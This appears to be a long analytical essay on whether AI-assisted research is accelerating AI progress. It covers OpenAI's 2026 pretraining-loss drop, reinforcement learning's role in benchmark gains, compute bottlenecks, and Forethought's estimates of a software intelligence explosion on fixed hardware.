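This account fits the dates and the slow period before 2026. It also explains why steady research could produce a sudden drop in the loss. Developers can release several models that share one pretrained model and differ only in later training. GPT-4o and o3, for instance, had almost the same loss. The loss then stays flat across releases while better pretraining methods accumulate, and it drops when the next full pretraining run uses all of them at once.

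But gw's explanation includes both larger runs and a backlog of ideas. The first would mean that compute produced the gain, while the second would mean that human researchers produced it with the help of two years of experiments. The two may also have multiplied each other's effects, since some methods save more compute in larger runs. OpenAI's published losses don't show how much each contributed.

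Pachocki gives compute the larger role over the long run. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he describes new algorithms as largely discoveries made while scaling up, and writes that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute." He has access to the private record, but the correlation could also arise because algorithmic progress and compute both grew as the company did.

### Better data and the choice of test

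OpenAI could have lowered its loss on its own code just by adding more code to the training text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions deciding how much code to include as an example of the unexciting work that might produce some of the gains. OpenAI had good reason to add more code as coding agents became more important. The lower loss would still be a real improvement for a company that wants agents to do research, but a reader could easily mistake it for a general gain in efficiency.

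Evidence from other models suggests that the choice of text may not matter much. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), compared the losses of downloadable models with their ECI scores and found about the same main result using loss on code, web pages or a mixture of texts. OpenAI's curve could still look different on other texts, because the developers of the downloadable models may not have changed their data in the same way as OpenAI did.

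A change of tokens is another possible source of error. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the record may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new set of tokens with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer on average, the model would make fewer but harder predictions for the same text, and its average loss per token would rise even if the model had not become worse. The switch could therefore have hidden some progress before 2026 and exaggerated the later acceleration. It could not have caused the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokens again.

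The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. But all the models predict the same text, so much of the random error should affect them in the same way. The milder acceleration in Anthropic's loss, on different data, is also some evidence that the change was real.

So better data is still a plausible part of the explanation, as Patel and Han's results for small models would suggest. The choice of test might explain some of OpenAI's gain, but probably not all of it.

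### Benchmarks did not speed up at the same time

If pretraining improved so quickly in 2026, benchmark scores should have risen faster too. METR looked for a matching change in ECI and in its own capability index, MCI, and found none. MCI comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. As Techkoll explains, a model can raise its benchmark scores by predicting text better or by making better use of a long written answer. Pretraining loss measures only the first ability, while ECI and MCI let models write at length. OpenAI's models have relied on each ability to varying degrees over time.

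Suppose that better reasoning raised the scores in 2024 and 2025 while the loss was flat, and that faster pretraining gains took over as the gains from reasoning slowed. The scores could then rise steadily throughout. In that case, the sevenfold change in the loss would reflect a shift in the source of progress, with little or no increase in its speed. METR has not yet tested this idea.

Developers teach models to reason at length mainly through large-scale reinforcement learning. Kaplan writes that it greatly increased capabilities on measures such as ECI but hardly changed the loss. Ivanov similarly found that, among downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

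Critics therefore argue that reinforcement learning, rather than AI-assisted research, explains the faster benchmark progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compared the two companies' ECI records. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because they were not yet good enough, so nostalgebraist questions crediting them with Anthropic's similar one. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

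| Company | Faster benchmark progress | Faster decline in loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From 2024, about 2 times | From February 2026, about 7 times |
| Anthropic | From October 2025, about 1.9 times | In 2026, less clearly |

Epoch AI also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, when developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted tasks. That would fit the critics' view, since a general gain in research ability should have raised these scores too.

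Reinforcement learning can't explain the drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss, but it can explain why benchmark scores began rising faster before then. It also weakens the case that AI labour doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, although AI agents could have helped Anthropic develop its reinforcement learning.

### What records of training compute would settle

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger runs would explain the faster decline. If their losses were much lower than that curve predicts, then, apart from any effect of the test itself, OpenAI must have improved its methods or data. The same graph would show whether GPT-5.5 matched GPT-4.5 with less compute.

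Comparing a single training run of each model would still mix the effect of new methods with gains that appear only at larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks companies to publish scaling curves for the methods they used each year. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the apparent efficiency gain is 3.3-fold.

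The company should then train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the gain at the old scale is a factor of 2.5. This lower figure better indicates what new methods can achieve when compute stops growing.

To separate the effect of better data from that of better methods, OpenAI would also have to train models with old methods on new data and with new methods on old data, as Patel and Han did at a much smaller scale. Records of training compute alone could not show whether people or agents had found the improvements, or how many experiments they needed. Finding that out would require the date of each major idea, the labour that went into it and the compute used to test it.

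## How fast automated researchers could go on a fixed stock of compute

Suppose AI systems could do all of a laboratory's research, but its stock of chips stopped growing. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more able ones, so research labour could still increase enormously. Compute for experiments would not increase, so progress would depend on how well labour can replace experiments and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

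### The ceiling on research effort

The ceiling follows from the production function for research labour, L, and experiment compute, E:

R = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As before, a is the weight on labour. Set E to 1 and let L grow. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, then ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the second term remains. Compared with its level when L was also 1, research effort can therefore rise by a factor of at most

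(1 − a)^(1/ρ)

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. At σ = 1 the formula becomes L^a · E^(1 − a), which has no ceiling. With a still at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour then multiplies research effort by the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

| σ | ρ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
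| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

After a thousandfold rise in labour, research effort is less than twice as high at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.91, but after a millionfold rise it is nine times as high. Giving compute a weight of two-thirds instead of half would lower the ceiling in the first row to 2.8. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ from laboratories' spending fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show whether a ceiling exists.

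A laboratory that had reached its maximum research speed would still make progress, but more and more slowly. For example, if efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles, then with constant effort each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

The formula also leaves out the compute needed to run AI researchers, which use the same chips as the experiments. At σ = 1 with equal weights, a laboratory would do best to give half of its research compute to AI researchers. Halving the compute for experiments would lower research effort by 29%, which is small compared with a 32-fold gain.

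### Why the ceiling might be high

Tom Davidson argued for a high ceiling in Forethought's 2025 analysis of compute bottlenecks. Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at 32 or higher.

One reason is that labour seems to replace capital more easily over long periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that a sudden surplus of workers achieves little at first, because production methods suit the old mix of workers and machines. Later, he thinks, people invent methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks rather than years, though they would still have to wait for any experiments the new methods required.

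The usual estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, but not of having better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers about how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. Sceptics can object that only experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs matter, and that the number of these stays fixed. Davidson replies that the last decade doesn't fit this view. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run fell significantly. If such experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

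This is a reasonable objection, but it relies on the total number of chips in the world. If the leading laboratories gained a larger share of those chips, the number of large experiments they could run may not have fallen. Progress can also appear steady while research slows, because methods such as the Transformer save more compute as training runs grow.

Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, since unlimited labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. But sceptics dispute how much this work could achieve, so the argument will persuade few of them. Davidson cautiously estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

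### Feedback and diminishing returns

Even without a ceiling, progress could slow because ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, weighs this against the feedback from better AI researchers. A "software intelligence explosion" is AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone.

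Eth and Davidson illustrate the balance with a simple model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. The next doubling needs more papers, but there are also more researchers to write them.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples each time | Months | Papers needed, if the number rises by half each time | Months |
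|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down. If it needs only one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the times for all the doublings add up to only eight months. Efficiency in the model would then be infinite, but physical limits would stop the process first.

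The returns to research, r, measure this balance as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The two cases in the table correspond to r values of about 0.63 and 1.7.

Progress can be fast even as it slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After these five doublings, which take about ten months in total, software would be 32 times as efficient.

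Eth and Davidson take their estimates of r from Epoch AI, which compared growth in efficiency with growth in research in several fields. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

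Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, because measures of training efficiency leave out later training and new capabilities. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because researchers made these gains while their computing power was growing. Both adjustments depend heavily on judgement, and the final range includes values on both sides of 1.

Training time is another obstacle. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. A frontier training run takes months. Eth and Davidson answer that a laboratory could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For instance, it could use a 30-fold gain to cut training time to a third and put the remaining tenfold gain into a better model. This would slow the early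 rounds but need not prevent acceleration.

### Simulating full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, puts these arguments into a simulation. It starts from the scenario in Forethought's earlier interviews, in which each researcher has 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. But the stock of compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

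The simulation assumes that σ is 1, so research effort has no ceiling. In its median version, labour and compute have equal weights, and extra copies partly duplicate each other's work. Using 30 times as many researchers therefore speeds up software progress only 2.8-fold, while making each one think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold. The two changes together give a 15-fold speed-up. Interviews with researchers implied factors of 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

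For the returns to research, they began with the estimate for image recognition and adjusted it in steps.

| Step | Median returns |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add the more capable models that efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Allow for experiment compute that no longer grows | 3 |
| Allow for hardware that stays at one scale | 1.7 |
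| Allow for ideas becoming harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The fifth step multiplies the returns by 9/16, the ratio of Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month halving time for image recognition to Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to growing hardware, but it could also be statistical error.

Language models provide a check on this step. In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought calculates that pretraining efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The ratio between these doubling times is almost the same. But the Transformer accounted for nearly all of the gain at constant compute, and a lab that already uses Transformers can't count on another invention of that size.

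The simulation gives a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that at least ten years would. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress would require six years' worth of software progress.

Much of the speed comes from the initial jump. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed for a year, it would deliver eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. Further acceleration is slight at the median settings. At first, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and the returns fall to 1 about a sixth of the way to the limits of what software can achieve.

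Davidson and Houlden put those limits 6 to 16 powers of ten above the first fully automated research system, and acknowledge that the estimate involves much guesswork. They suggest AI could learn more efficiently than the human brain because, by Chinchilla's rule, the brain has far too little experience for its number of connections. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), research fellow James Tillman doubts this argument, which implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

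### How much fixed compute lowers the returns

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reached a less favourable result in 2025. They too assumed that σ is 1, but gave compute a weight of two-thirds, based on its estimated share of laboratories' research spending.

OpenAI's spending on compute had grown an estimated 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. A weighted average of the two growth rates implies that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of language models grew threefold a year, slightly slower than research effort, so the returns to research were slightly below 1.

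That figure applies to a laboratory whose staff and compute are both growing. If compute stays fixed, only labour can raise research effort, and its weight is one-third, so ten times the labour gives only 2.2 times the effort. The effective returns are therefore a third as high, or about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill also estimated returns from the number of published papers on image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Those estimates were above 1, but they also fall below 1 when divided by three.

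So progress can slow down even if research effort has no ceiling. Davidson and Houlden also lowered their estimate by only a quarter to account for experiment compute that stops growing. They argued that growing compute had not increased the number of near-full-size experiments, and that work on later stages of training needs such experiments less. If they had lowered it by two-thirds and left the other steps unchanged, their median would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2, so the size of this disputed reduction can determine whether progress accelerates in the median case.

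Ho and Whitfill did not consider their own estimates reliable. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the Transformer's shortcuts between layers, which came from image recognition, and figures from laboratories leave out academic research. The standard model of research also implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, although some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

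They therefore proposed experiments instead of further analysis of the same records. One experiment could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their results to measure how much a shortage of compute holds them back. Others could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or how much of the progress comes from data. Patel and Han have since tested the role of data in small models. Very few organisations can afford the training runs needed to test methods at frontier scale.

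### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question from the other end. They ask how much a better model would have to help researchers for AI progress to keep accelerating while chips and human labour stay fixed. Their condition multiplies three terms:

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

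They set the first term to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. For the third term, they use Epoch AI's data on training compute and ECI scores. Each 1% increase in effective compute adds about 0.065 points, so gaining one point takes about 15% more effective compute. The condition then requires the second term to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than 15%.

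To see where the threshold comes from, suppose a laboratory improves its algorithms by 15% and gains one ECI point. The easiest improvements are now gone, so with returns of 1, the laboratory needs 15% more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. Progress speeds up if the better model supplies 20% more effort and slows down if it supplies only 10% more.

Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not shown that AI clearly made engineers more productive, so the researchers assumed it initially gave no benefit. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, below the threshold. By the same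 calculation, the staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive to reach the threshold.

The result depends strongly on the assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing one at a time. Its percentages are changes in natural logarithms, which are close to ordinary percentages when the changes are small.

| Assumption | Effect needed per ECI point | Estimated effect per ECI point |
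|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, with a weight of one-third in research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |

The tenfold rate is Ho's best guess for all stages of training. It arguably suits this calculation better than the threefold rate, which covers only pretraining, because later training also raises ECI scores. If the tenfold rate is right and research inputs still grew threefold a year, the condition already holds.

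However, research probably sped up by less than staff estimated. Cunningham and colleagues note that labour is only part of research and that staff very probably overestimated their gains. OpenAI's agents received a rapidly growing share of its research compute in 2026. If Anthropic's did too, part of the gain came from running more AI rather than from better models, and that part can't keep growing for long on a fixed stock of chips.

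The last row shows how averaging can mislead. Early coding agents helped little and later ones much more, so the next ECI point may be worth more than the average of the last 16. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. One plausible change to the inputs reverses the first half of that conclusion.

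### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Training compute could be a bottleneck as well as experiments, because the best algorithms may need large training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas for capability. The usual one is A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An extreme alternative is min(A, T) · T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two.

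| A | T | A · T | min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the second formula, better algorithms stop helping once A is larger than T. A laboratory with 100 units of training compute could automate all its research and make its algorithms ten times better without gaining any capability. If it then acquired ten times as much compute, capability would rise a hundredfold, because the laboratory could use the algorithms it had already found.

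The formula is meant to exaggerate the problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress for small models had been much slower than people had assumed, but they did not find that it had stopped.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the pessimistic reading, arguing that researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected runs to grow. Otherwise, they would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, they would look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

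Automated researchers with a fixed stock of compute may make faster progress if they shift towards algorithms that suit small runs. The NanoGPT contest supports this to some extent, but DeepSeek is a less encouraging example. It was short of good chips, yet its largest saving came from sparse mixture-of-experts models, which seem to work best in large runs. The algorithms that suit small runs could therefore be less valuable.

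Automated researchers would also have little compute each. If 900 times as much labour shared the same experiment compute, each unit of labour would have one nine-hundredth as much as before. Researchers could pool their compute for a few large tests, but most ideas would be tested only at small scale, where a method whose benefits depend on scale can look useless. A tight budget also affects which experiments researchers choose. For example, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tested only methods that fit its budget, which ruled out a full mixture-of-experts model.

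Scale dependence could also make acceleration more likely. Forethought suggests that each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms useful. If so, a laboratory that automates research when it can already train with 10³² FLOP may find many useful ideas that were worthless at 10²⁷. Past progress at smaller scales would then be a poor guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower. This matters most if compute grows quickly just before its growth stops, because researchers would have had little time to explore the newest algorithms.

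### How often companies measure progress

In November 2026, Davidson argued that scale dependence makes acceleration only slightly less likely. Scale dependence can inflate estimates of r. If a method saves more compute after training runs have grown, counting the full saving as algorithmic progress overstates what the same research would achieve with fixed compute.

The inflation depends on how much time separates the two measurements. If a company compares its newest methods with those it used a few months earlier, training compute will have grown little over that period. Both sets of methods include older inventions such as the Transformer, so the growing advantage of those inventions cancels out.

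Davidson gives the example of a company that trebles its training compute. Using the 2.5-fold gain at the old scale instead of the apparent 3.3-fold gain would lower r by about a quarter, because r depends on the logarithm of the gain. Even a reduction of that size could matter, since it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. But Davidson and Houlden had already lowered their estimate by 44% to allow for hardware that stays at one scale. If the right reduction is closer to a quarter, their median of 1.2 is too low.

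Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and the numbers in the example are made up. Frequent measurement also removes only most of the extra value that growing compute gives to new methods, and it does not show how many new methods researchers would have found if compute had not grown. Eth and Davidson had themselves raised the concern that each increase in scale may give researchers a fresh supply of easy improvements, which would run out on fixed hardware. To test this, a laboratory would have to hold the size of its training runs constant for several years and record how quickly its researchers still found improvements.

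### One-off and self-sustaining acceleration

AI can make research faster without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. If new agents double the speed of progress and it then stays at that level, the speed-up is a one-off. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only if the growth rate keeps rising as the technology improves, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips.

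They also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI researchers can improve only the first. Even if they reduce the compute it needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress may look explosive while the first process is improving, but the second soon accounts for nearly all of the compute used. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double its speed.

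Progress in 2026 was faster than many forecasters had expected. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave 8%. METR later estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this as a reason to expect automation much sooner. They now think AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

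nostalgebraist, who suspects that reinforcement learning explains the faster benchmark progress at both OpenAI and Anthropic, points out that each company sped up only once. The trend was close to a straight line both before and after the change. If feedback from AI research had been building up, the later line should have curved upwards. A single jump fits a one-off change better.

The straight line after Anthropic's jump is still short and the scores are noisy, so a slow acceleration remains possible. At the median settings in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before. If one doubling took three months, the next would be about three days shorter, a difference far too small to detect in benchmark scores from a handful of models.
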